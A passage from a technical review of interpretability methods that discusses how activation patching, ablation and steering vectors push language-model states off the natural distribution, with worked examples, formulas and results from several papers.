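The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus $\epsilon\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ controls how strongly training favours natural states. In a Llama-based model on a task about prices, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less accurate. The dataset contained few natural states with exactly the right values, so the experimenters had to generate a suitable text for each patch.

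They also tested a version that applies the loss only to the subspaces that DAS identifies as causal. They used artificial states with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The meaningful coordinates formed ten noisy clusters on a two-by-five grid, and a small network learned to tell them apart. Training with the usual DAS loss gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful coordinates. Training with only the counterfactual-latent loss reduced this to 0.007, and swaps were about as accurate (99.9%, compared with 99.7%).

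The learned subspaces also worked better on groups of clusters outside their training data. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.01 in earth mover's distance was associated with a drop of about 0.34 percentage points in accuracy on the new clusters, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, which might affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that greater distance caused the errors.

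Pulling states towards an average carries some risk because an average can be atypical. The risk is limited here because the loss changes only how DAS divides up two natural states and can't move the patched state freely. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure from natural states doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The method also needs natural states with the intended combination of values, so it can't help test a combination that never occurs.

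### Replacement values for ablation

Ablation is supposed to show how a network performs without a component, but the layers that read the component's output still need some value in its place. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the network needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network either treats the prompt as a different one or processes it in a way it never processed any training input. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. The second form of spoofing is the only one of these effects that is clearly off-distribution.

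**Zero ablation** replaces a component's whole output with zeros, including the part that is the same on every prompt. If the output along some direction has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, zero is 10 standard deviations from the mean. Zero ablation can also prevent one component from cancelling another's output. In the Llama 2 model described earlier, zeroing the output of the block that cancels the first token's spike would leave the spike in place.

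Replacing a head's output with **the mean** keeps the constant part and removes the variation. As explained earlier, the mean can have the highest density of any value and still be atypical. If the outputs of a 64-dimensional head, as in GPT-2 Small, follow a standard Gaussian, only about one in 7.5 billion is within half the usual distance of the mean. If the outputs form separate clusters, the mean may not even have a high density.

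How far mean ablation moves the residual stream off-distribution depends on how many components we ablate. Suppose the residual stream is a 768-dimensional Gaussian, and one head supplies 1% of its variance, independently of the rest. Fixing that head's output at its mean lowers the average squared distance from the centre by 1%. This is well within the normal range, because the squared distance of natural states has a standard deviation of about 5% of its average. But researchers often ablate everything except a circuit, a small set of components that they think performs a task. If the circuit supplies only 10% of the variance, the average squared distance falls by 90%, or about 18 standard deviations.

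**Added noise** obscures information without removing all of it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines a popular method that adds noise to the embeddings of key tokens, such as the name of a landmark, then restores clean activations one component at a time to see which of them recover the answer. The restored activations are natural, but the rest of the run is not. The noise is three times as large as the natural standard deviation of the embeddings, so their squared distance from the mean becomes about 10 times its natural value. If embeddings in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions were Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, this squared distance would be more than 250 standard deviations above its natural average.

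Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the embeddings of key tokens with replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In a search for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of the feed-forward networks, two to five times as high as the peak with replaced tokens. The choice of method also changed which attention heads seemed important in GPT-2 Small. One head in the first layer normally helps to detect repeated names, but under noise it appeared to make the model worse. It had largely stopped attending to the earlier name, probably because it reads the noisy embeddings directly.

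They regard this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model off distribution, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacing tokens because this keeps the corrupted prompt ordinary, although the patched run is still not ordinary because it mixes states from two prompts. The result also depends on which replacement a researcher chooses, as Heimersheim and Nanda stressed a year later.

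**Resampling** replaces a component's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt. Unlike the mean, this preserves the component's whole distribution, including its variation. It breaks the dependence between that component and everything else. If $A$ is the component's output and $B$ is the rest of the state, natural pairs follow $p(a, b)$, while resampled pairs follow $p(a)\,p(b)$. The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is the mutual information between the parts:

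$$I(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,b)}\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is zero only if they are independent. Suppose each part is a single number with standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Their mutual information is then about 1.96 nats. The difference between them naturally has a standard deviation of 0.14, but resampling raises this to 1.41. A typical resampled pair is therefore easy to recognise as unnatural, although each number in it is ordinary.

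If we resample several components, we also have to decide whether to take their replacement activations from the same prompt. Using one prompt preserves the relations among the replaced components, while using a different prompt for each breaks those relations too.

**Optimised constants** are Li and Janson's proposal. They replace a component's output $A(x)$ with the constant that least disturbs the network's predictions over a set of prompts:

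$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal prediction, $M_A(X, a)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average $\mathcal{L}$ than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mix of constants, and their average can't be lower than the value for the best one.

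Li and Janson compared these methods in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, say that one gives something to the other, and stop before the recipient's name, which the model has to predict. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The table converts their results for the median component into multiples of the damage from the optimised constant. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of components and counterfactual ablation's ranking.

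| Replacement | Damage relative to the optimised constant | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Resampled output | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 3.2 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual output | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 1 | 0.91 |

Resampling a component's output did more damage than replacing it with the mean, even though a resampled output is typical of the component and the mean may not be. This would happen even in a network with no unusual response to unnatural states. Suppose the component's output has variance $s^2$ and damage is proportional to the squared change in that output. The average squared change is $s^2$ when the output is replaced with the mean and $2s^2$ when it is replaced with an independent sample. Supplying the wrong city can also harm an answer more than supplying no city. We therefore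 can't use damage to measure how far a state has moved off distribution.

The optimised constant need not resemble any natural output, since the search minimises only the damage to the model's performance. It also preserves information that a component gives on every prompt in the set. Suppose a head only signals that a sentence is about giving something to someone, and does so identically in every test sentence. Both the mean and the optimised constant would keep that signal, so the head would appear useless. Zero ablation, though arbitrary, could reveal the head's role by removing the signal.

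### Breaking dependence on purpose

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It tests a specific hypothesis about a network by resampling, which here means replacing activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

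Suppose we hypothesize that the only information a certain head passes to later layers is which city a landmark is in. We could then replace its output on "The Colosseum is in" with its output on "The Pantheon is in", because both landmarks are in Rome. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should still answer "Rome". Using the output for the Eiffel Tower instead would be a different test, since under the hypothesis this could change the answer.

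If the Pantheon patch changes the answer, there are at least two possible explanations. The head may carry something else that matters, such as the name of the landmark, or later layers may depend on the head's output matching other parts of the state in a way the hypothesis left out. The hypothesis is incomplete in both cases, so the test is useful even though the patched state may never occur naturally. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence. The activation plateaus described earlier show that a network can tolerate sizeable changes to its state, so the answer might stay the same despite a mismatch that would change it if the mismatch were larger.

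Grant and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as causal scrubbing create divergent states on purpose. Natural runs often can't separate the effects of two parts that always vary together. If two heads both indicate Rome on every prompt about Rome and Paris on every prompt about Paris, natural activations won't show which head the later layers use. We can find out by leaving one head at Rome and setting the other to Paris. That combination never occurs in natural runs, so a rule against off-distribution states would also rule out the experiment.

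Patching and ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same heads. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which several components add their contributions to a decision. In this model, the ability to change a decision by patching a component depends on a different quantity from the ability to change it by ablating that component, and neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions.

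For example, suppose a model answers "Paris" if the sum of two heads' contributions is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. Each head contributes −0.5 on the Colosseum prompt and +0.75 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Zeroing one head on the Colosseum prompt leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "Rome" and the head looks dispensable. Patching the same head from the Eiffel Tower prompt gives −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so the answer changes to "Paris" and the head looks decisive. Both results are correct, because patching one head is enough to change the answer even though neither head alone is necessary for "Rome".

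The natural sums in this example are −1 and +1.5, so neither intervention produces a sum that occurs on the original prompts. This is not a problem if we claim only that each head can influence the answer, but it matters more if we claim to have found how the model normally chooses between the cities. Grant and colleagues draw this distinction in their conference slides as the difference between finding "a" pathway and finding "the" pathway.

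## States made by steering

Activation patching inserts values that the network produced on another run. Steering instead adds a vector to the activations the network has just computed, so the resulting state can be arbitrarily far from natural ones. As explained earlier, almost surely no input produces a steered state exactly. Its distance from natural states depends on how a researcher builds the vector, how strongly they add it, and at how many positions.

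### Strength, direction and repetition

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compute the usual difference between averages from 50 pairs of prompts for each trait, such as formality, with more of the trait in one prompt than in the other. If $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the prompts in pair $i$, the vector and the steered state are

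$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right], \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \lambda v$$

Luo and colleagues found that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the state. If the two are at right angles, adding a vector of equal length turns the state by 45° and makes it 41% longer. Adding one twice as long turns it by 63° and more than doubles its length. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, predictions began to change noticeably after a rotation of about 40°.

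The length that steering adds to the residual stream vector can matter even though normalisation removes it from each layer's input. If steering doubles the vector's length, each later layer's contribution is only half as large relative to the stream.

A weaker intervention can produce a less natural state than a stronger one. Suppose one coordinate clusters around −5 in neutral text and +5 in cheerful text, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The difference between the averages is 10. Adding 10 to a neutral state gives about +5, which is ordinary for cheerful text. Adding only 5 gives about 0, which is in the empty gap between the clusters. Adding 10 to a state that is already cheerful gives about 15, which is 10 standard deviations from the nearest cluster.

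The measured difference also contains sampling error. If the 100 prompts were unrelated and a coordinate had standard deviation $s$, the error in that coordinate of $v$ would be about $s\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2s$. Over all coordinates, the length of the error would be about a fifth of a typical state's distance from the mean, and a large $\lambda$ would magnify it. Closely matched pairs reduce the error because the two prompts in each pair share most of what varies between texts.

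Researchers often add the same vector at every token position. Suppose this shifts each state by half a standard deviation along $v$. One such state looks ordinary, but if natural states varied independently between positions, the average over 100 of them would be 5 of its own standard deviations from its usual value. In real text, states can vary together, as when a cheerful review shifts most of its states in the same direction. A repeated shift can then be more natural than a shift at one position that conflicts with its neighbours. But cheerful text is unlikely to shift every noun, comma and formatting marker by exactly the same amount. The total shift can also grow along the text, because the network computes later states from steered earlier ones and researchers then add the vector again.

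*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. On average, all seven types shifted the output as intended, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one.

### A diffusion model of activations

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion natural states, partly to move steered states back towards the natural distribution. They first rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1. In each training step, they take a natural state $z_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

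$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

The diffusion model receives $z_t$ and $t$, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the state by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{u}_\theta(z_t, t) - (\varepsilon - z_0) \rVert^2\right]$$

This objective is known as flow matching. To generate a new state, the model starts with pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps against the predicted difference until it reaches $t = 0$. Repairing a steered state uses only the second half of this path:

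1. Add the steering vector to the state and rescale the result.
2. Mix the result half and half with fresh noise, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$.
3. Run the diffusion model from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0$ in about 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and put the repaired state back into the language model.

A single denoising step would pull natural states towards their mean, but many small steps avoid this. If natural states follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ along some direction, an ideal diffusion model turns a shift of $\delta$ into an average shift of $\delta s/\sqrt{s^2+1}$ and leaves the natural spread unchanged. About 71% of the shift remains when $s = 1$, and 1% when $s = 0.01$. The procedure therefore mostly removes the part of a steering vector that lies along directions in which natural states hardly vary.

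By the Fréchet distances given earlier, states that the diffusion model generates from pure noise are closer to natural states than SAE reconstructions are, though the difference is much smaller for the larger Llama. For the smaller Llama, the diffusion model's distance fell from 0.68 to 0.53 as it grew from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. At its largest, it had about three times as many parameters as the language model itself, though it modeled the states of only one layer.

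Luo and colleagues also applied the same repair procedure to real, unsteered states from the larger Llama. The table compares the resulting rise in prediction loss with the rise from SAE reconstructions.

| Loss increase (lower is better) | Diffusion model | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0513 | 0.1976 |
| Chat model | 0.0860 | 0.2224 |

If the losses are in nats, the diffusion model's increase of 0.0513 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5%, compared with 18% for the SAE. This difference partly reflects how much of the original state each method keeps. With no added noise, the diffusion procedure would return the original state exactly and add no loss, so a small increase doesn't prove that its states are more natural. When the methods were moved from the base model to the chat model, the loss increase grew by 68% for the diffusion model and 13% for the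 SAE, although the diffusion model's was still much lower.

Another test suggests that the diffusion model learned more than the mean and covariance of the states. Luo and colleagues looked for single units whose activity predicted the answers to yes/no questions, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. Across 113 questions, the best units in the diffusion model for the larger Llama averaged an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for units in Llama's own feed-forward networks and 0.76 for SAE directions.

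Repairing steered states also made the output more fluent for the same steering effect. Luo and colleagues steered with 500 SAE directions, vectors for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and a vector for positive sentiment. An AI judge scored the text for fluency and for how well it showed the intended concept. In one sentiment example, the model without repair kept repeating that its narrator was a very good student, while the repaired version wrote an ordinary sentence about a childhood story.

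At matched fluency, the repaired states scored higher on the concept than the unrepaired ones. Weaker steering alone can't explain this gain. The repair does weaken the shift, which would make text more fluent, but it would also lower the concept score. The noise alone doesn't explain the gain either, because sentiment steering improved as the diffusion model received more training at the same noise level. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as the average state. Strong steering can still harm fluency after repair. In the paper's examples of the evil persona, the text scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency with or without repair.

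The diffusion model processes one token's state at a time, so a state from a cheerful film review would count as natural even in the middle of a history textbook. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual states, but it would not flag a state that is unusual only for its context.

### Steering along a curve

A generative model repairs a state after steering has displaced it. Another approach is to steer along a path through states that already look natural, as in the belief-manifold experiments described earlier. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They reduced the layer-28 states to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages.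 The days appeared in order around a loop.

If the loop were a circle of radius $r$, Tuesday and Friday would be three-sevenths of the way around it from each other. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be $0.22r$ from the centre and between about $0.8r$ and $1.2r$ from every day of the week. The shorter path along the loop would pass through Wednesday and Thursday.

When the model was steered along the curve, its probability moved smoothly from one day to the next, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. On some tasks, unrelated tokens near the middle of the line became more likely than any single answer of the correct type. Wurgaft and colleagues saw something similar in a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Steering its states in a straight line produced frames in which the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

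To score naturalness, they fitted a second curve $\mathcal{M}_y$ through the model's average output distributions for each answer. These distributions cover the possible answers plus one category for everything else. If $p(t)$ is the output at point $t$ on a steering path, the score is

$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}_y}\left[-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right] dt$$

The quantity in brackets is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. A low score means the outputs stay close to the fitted curve throughout.

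In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to find activation states that would produce those outputs. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the results for all four tasks.

| Task | Naturalness score, curved | Naturalness score, straight | $R^2$, optimised path | $R^2$, straight path |
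|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimiser's objective was to match the outputs, yet its paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. It could change only 32 dimensions, which Wurgaft and colleagues had chosen from natural variation, and this restriction helped keep its paths near the curve. The $R^2$ also does not measure any departure outside the few directions in which the activation curve extends.

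"Natural" here means close to a fitted curve, which is a weaker condition than being typical of recorded states. No day lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the curve between their averages may pass through states that no question produces. Averaging also removes the variation between individual prompts, so even the averages can be atypical, as explained earlier. The results show that the curve is a much better route than a straight line, but not that every state on it is in distribution.

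Wurgaft and colleagues also had to know the order of the answers in advance, and whether that order was a loop. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replaced this knowledge with a learned encoder. They trained it so that the distance between two encoded states matched the difference between the outputs those states produce, then looked for the shortest path by that distance.

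On weekdays, the learned path had a naturalness score of 0.0085 (lower is better), compared with about 0.101 for both the straight line and the fitted curve. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, which come from a different experiment. The learned path also did better on months, with 0.046 against 0.112 for the better alternative, but worse on letters, with 0.035 against 0.023, and on ages, with 0.53 against 0.19.

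The learned method's worse naturalness scores on letters and ages may not mean much, because the other two methods hardly steered the model there. A path that leaves the output almost unchanged can score as very natural. At the end of the ages path, the model gave the target answer a probability of 0.785 with the learned method and 0.138 with the others. Oozeer and colleagues also point out that the comparison is uneven, because the learned method replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the state, while the others replaced only a 64-dimensional part and kept the rest.

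The near tie between the straight line and the fitted curve also casts doubt on the earlier result, in which the curve had a large advantage on weekdays. Oozeer and colleagues used the chat version of the model, and under 5% of the states on either path made a weekday the top prediction. The advantage of curved steering may therefore depend on details of how a researcher inserts the states. Both papers also cover only simple ordered concepts and next-token predictions, so neither shows that a concept such as sycophancy has a curve to follow.

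### Removing a concept along natural directions

Concept erasure removes information about one attribute, such as a person's gender, while trying to preserve everything else in the state. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) restrict each change to directions in which nearby natural states vary. They estimate these directions by running PCA on each state's nearest natural neighbours. They then train a classifier to detect the attribute, keep only the part of its gradient that lies along the local directions, and move the state by no more than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. They repeat this many times, retraining the classifier every eight rounds.

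MANCE was tested on 13 language models and three attributes. After an attribute was erased, a new classifier was trained to predict it, and its accuracy was compared with always guessing the most common label. The tests also checked how well a classifier could predict an attribute that should survive, such as profession when gender is erased. When that accuracy was allowed to fall by at most one percentage point, adding MANCE to an earlier linear method called LEACE reduced accuracy on the erased attribute from 19.1 points above guessing to 1.5.

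A version without the local constraint did much worse. It left 5.7 points and met the one-point limit in only 20 of the 39 settings, while the strongest version of MANCE left 1.6 points and met the limit in 33. The unconstrained version also used one step size for every state instead of adapting it to the distance between neighbours, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of direction.

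These tests measure what classifiers can read from the edited vectors, not how a language model would behave with them. A state can also be typical of text in general but wrong for the text it came from. For example, if a biography keeps using "she", its states normally reveal gender. An edited state that doesn't reveal gender might resemble states from other texts but never occur at that point in the biography.

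### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a steering vector that works reliably may not be how the model itself represents a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many vectors have the same effect, so the output can't identify one of them as the model's own. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the state on prompt $x$, the scores after a small amount of steering are approximately

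$$o(x, \lambda) \approx o(x, 0) + \lambda J(x)\,v$$

Suppose a nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$. Then $J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v$, so steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same scores as steering with $v$. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ also gives the same scores, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

The proof applies only while the linear approximation holds. It also needs a direction that has no effect on any prompt, even though $J(x)$ changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that such matrices have low effective rank, but this shows only that many directions have little effect, while the proof needs one with none. Exact equivalence across all prompts is therefore unproven. Approximate equivalence is more plausible, and it is enough to make a behavioural test ambiguous.

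Their experiments are less convincing than the basic argument. They added random vectors of length 1, at right angles to $v$, while steering a Llama and a Qwen model, and used classifiers to score the text for five traits. Scores with and without the extra vector differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. But Luo and colleagues report an average state length of 11.6 near the middle of the base version of this Llama model. A vector of length 1 would turn such a state by only about 5°, so the result may just confirm that models tolerate small random changes.

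Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared $v$ with the direction of greatest variance among the same prompts. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. They emphasise a pair of sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 and call them nearly opposite, but the angle between them is about 123°. The sign of a direction of greatest variance is also arbitrary, so the same method could equally have given +0.54. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

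Non-identifiability means that a vector can make the text more formal when added without being the model's representation of formality. Steering can still work, and the trait can still have a representation. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, points to additional assumptions such as sparsity and statistical independence.

Naturalness could be another such constraint, because vectors with the same effect on the output can produce very different states. Suppose natural states have a standard deviation of 0.01 along $v_0$, and later layers ignore that direction. Adding a $v_0$ of length 1 leaves the output unchanged but moves the state by 100 standard deviations. A researcher could therefore choose $v$ over $v + v_0$. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly suggest that fitting curves to natural states would rule out some degenerate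 explanations. But this constraint can't separate traits that always occur together. If formal text in the sample always had longer sentences, the most natural vector would combine formality with sentence length.

### Judging a state by its output

Fluent output is weak evidence that a steered state is natural. The state may be unusual in a direction that later layers don't use, or later layers may suppress a small departure, as in the activation plateaus. The steering may also have been too weak to affect the output.

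As an invented example, suppose natural states give fluent text 99% of the time and a certain kind of off-distribution state does so 80% of the time. Fluent text then multiplies the odds that the state is natural by only about 1.2, while broken text multiplies the odds that it is off-distribution by 20. Broken text is the stronger evidence whenever natural states rarely produce it and off-distribution states produce it more often, but still less than half the time.

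Broken text doesn't prove that a steered state is off-distribution, because natural states can produce it too. A prompt full of repeated phrases leads to more repetition, and a garbled prompt may lead to a garbled reply. The model in the number-list experiments gave unusually spread-out predictions after the source changed, though nobody had edited its states. A steering vector can also produce a state that is ordinary in itself but conflicts with the rest of the text. And an SAE direction may not match the description a judge uses to score it.

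In their repair experiments, Luo and colleagues changed how natural the states were and observed the effect on the text, which gives better evidence than fluency alone. The text improved, which suggests that departures from the natural distribution caused at least some of the broken output. The improvement doesn't show that every repaired state that produces fluent text is natural, or that every remaining fault comes from an unnatural state.

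### What steering adds to natural inputs

A network's later layers define an output for every possible activation state, including those that no text produces. Natural inputs reveal these outputs only for natural states. In the earlier example, a network that switches from neutral to cheerful text when the coordinate exceeds 0 would behave the same as one that switches at 2 on nearly all natural inputs. Steering a neutral state gradually from −5 to +5 would show where each network switches.

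Almost no ordinary state falls between 0 and 2, so knowing where the switch occurs helps little in explaining how the network handles ordinary text. It is more useful for predicting what would happen if a new kind of text, or further training, produced states in that range.

Steering can also show whether later layers respond to a pattern found in natural states. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated their experiment with the word grids described earlier, which some models represent but use little. When they moved a state along one axis of a surface fitted to the grid, the predicted position changed along that axis and stayed nearly constant along the other. The later layers therefore responded to position on the surface. However, the averages used to build the surface also contain each word's identity, which could account for some of the effect.

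Steering doesn't show how often a state occurs, because the researcher chooses the strength $\lambda$. A sweep from −5 to +5 covers the gap between the clusters as thoroughly as the clusters themselves. To learn anything about the model's activation distribution, or the probabilities it assigns to different texts, a researcher has to combine the steering results with a sample of natural runs.

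## When a departure changes what an experiment shows

Patching, ablation and steering often produce unnatural states. These are only a problem if they change why the experiment gave its result, which depends partly on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Departures that don't affect the output

As explained earlier, adding a vector that later layers ignore leaves the output unchanged, even if it moves the state far from every natural one. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any function $\psi$, such as everything the network computes after the altered layer. For a set of states $X$, they define the behavioural null-space as

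$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}$$

They propose that a departure in this set is harmless to claims about $\psi$ as a whole. It can still undermine a claim about a layer inside $\psi$, because that layer's output may change before a later layer removes the difference. Researchers sometimes need such a departure, because they show that a direction has no effect by moving states along it.

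Unnatural combinations can be harmless too. Suppose two variables always rise and fall together, as in the natural pairs (1, 1) and (5, 5), and later layers use only the sign of the second. Patching the second variable can give (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the second variable is still positive. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless if the claim is only about which directions the network uses. But the unchanged output doesn't show that the second variable has no effect at all, and someone who read it that way would be misled.

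### A decision that flips for the wrong reason

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how a hidden pathway (a unit, direction or circuit that natural states leave inactive) can produce a misleading success. It takes a state with four coordinates, passes it through three ReLU units and adds up the results:

$$s = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

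A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state minus the average class B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a class B state should change its class to A.

| State | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
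| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both decisions flip to class A. The first flips only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. The second flips through unit 1, which is also active for the first natural A state. A researcher who saw only the scores would count two successes. A score of 0.5 would not look odd, because the second natural A state has the same score.

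Distance doesn't distinguish the two flips either. Each altered state is about 0.87 from the nearest natural state and 0.5 from the line between the two class A states.

In the same circuit, a huge departure can be harmless. Raising $h_3$ pushes unit 3 further below zero, so adding a million to $h_3$ wouldn't change any of the four natural scores. But lowering $h_3$ by even 0.1 activates unit 3 on both class A states. The behavioural null-space can therefore contain a vector but not its negative, so despite its name it needn't be a linear space.

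### Projecting back onto class A

One remedy Grant and colleagues suggest is to project an altered state onto the convex hull of the intended class, here the line segment between the two class A states. For the first altered state, the closest point on that segment is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 is inactive there, as intended, but so are the other two units. The score is 0, so the decision returns to class B. They take this as confirmation that the departure, rather than a natural mechanism, caused the original flip.

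The circuit doesn't support that inference. The midpoint isn't a natural state, although it is inside the hull. It is also the only point on the segment that scores 0. At the point $(t, 1-t, 1, 0)$, the score is

$$s = \text{ReLU}(0.5t - 0.25) + \text{ReLU}(0.5 - t)$$

which is positive for every $t$ except 0.5. The projection moved the state to the one place in the hull of class A that the circuit classifies as B.

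The second altered state projects onto the same midpoint, so it also loses its flip, even though that flip used a unit that is active on natural inputs. Because projection removes both flips, losing a flip doesn't show that a hidden pathway caused it. Projecting onto a local PCA surface gives the same result here, because the class A states vary in only one direction.

We learn more by leaving the altered state alone and restricting the units that read it. If we limit each unit to the range it has on natural class A states, unit 3 must stay at zero. The first altered state's score then falls from 0.5 to 0, while the second's stays at 0.25.

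Grant and colleagues also give an algorithm for deciding whether a departure is harmful. It takes the part of the altered state that a local projection removes, adds this part to other natural states, and classifies the departure as harmful if any output changes by more than a set tolerance. In the circuit, the removed parts are (0, 0, 0, −0.5) and (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Adding the first changes the scores of natural states by up to 0.5, and adding the second changes them by up to 0.25, so with zero tolerance the algorithm classifies both departures as harmful. With a tolerance between 0.25 and 0.5, it would classify only the first as harmful, but a researcher would have no obvious reason to choose such a tolerance.

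### Effects that appear only in other contexts

A departure can have no effect in the contexts a researcher tests but change the output elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. If $C_1$ is the set of tested contexts and $C$ is a wider set, the dormant changes are

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X, C_1) \setminus \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, C)$$

which are the vectors that have no effect anywhere in $C_1$ but have an effect somewhere in $C$.

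To illustrate the danger, they add a third class, C, and a number $c$ representing the context. For the first altered state, classes A and B both score 0.25 and class C scores $c - 0.5$. Ties go to A, so the prediction is A until $c$ exceeds 0.75, after which it is C. For every natural state, class C scores $c - 1$ and doesn't win until $c$ exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the intervention at $c = 0.5$ would get the expected answer and have no warning that the same intervention makes the model predict C at $c = 1$.

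The second altered state avoids this problem because it gives the three units exactly the same values as the first natural A state, so it leads to the same prediction whatever the context.

Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any departure outside the null-space. They accept that nobody can test every context.

### The dispute over subspace patching

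Researchers were arguing about hidden pathways before they had this vocabulary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching a subspace can change a model's output in the intended way even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. They called this an interpretability illusion. It needs two directions:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but later layers ignore it.
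- A dormant direction could change the output, but it hardly varies between natural prompts.

Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in the disconnected one to push the state along the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the number, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$:

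1. Patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.
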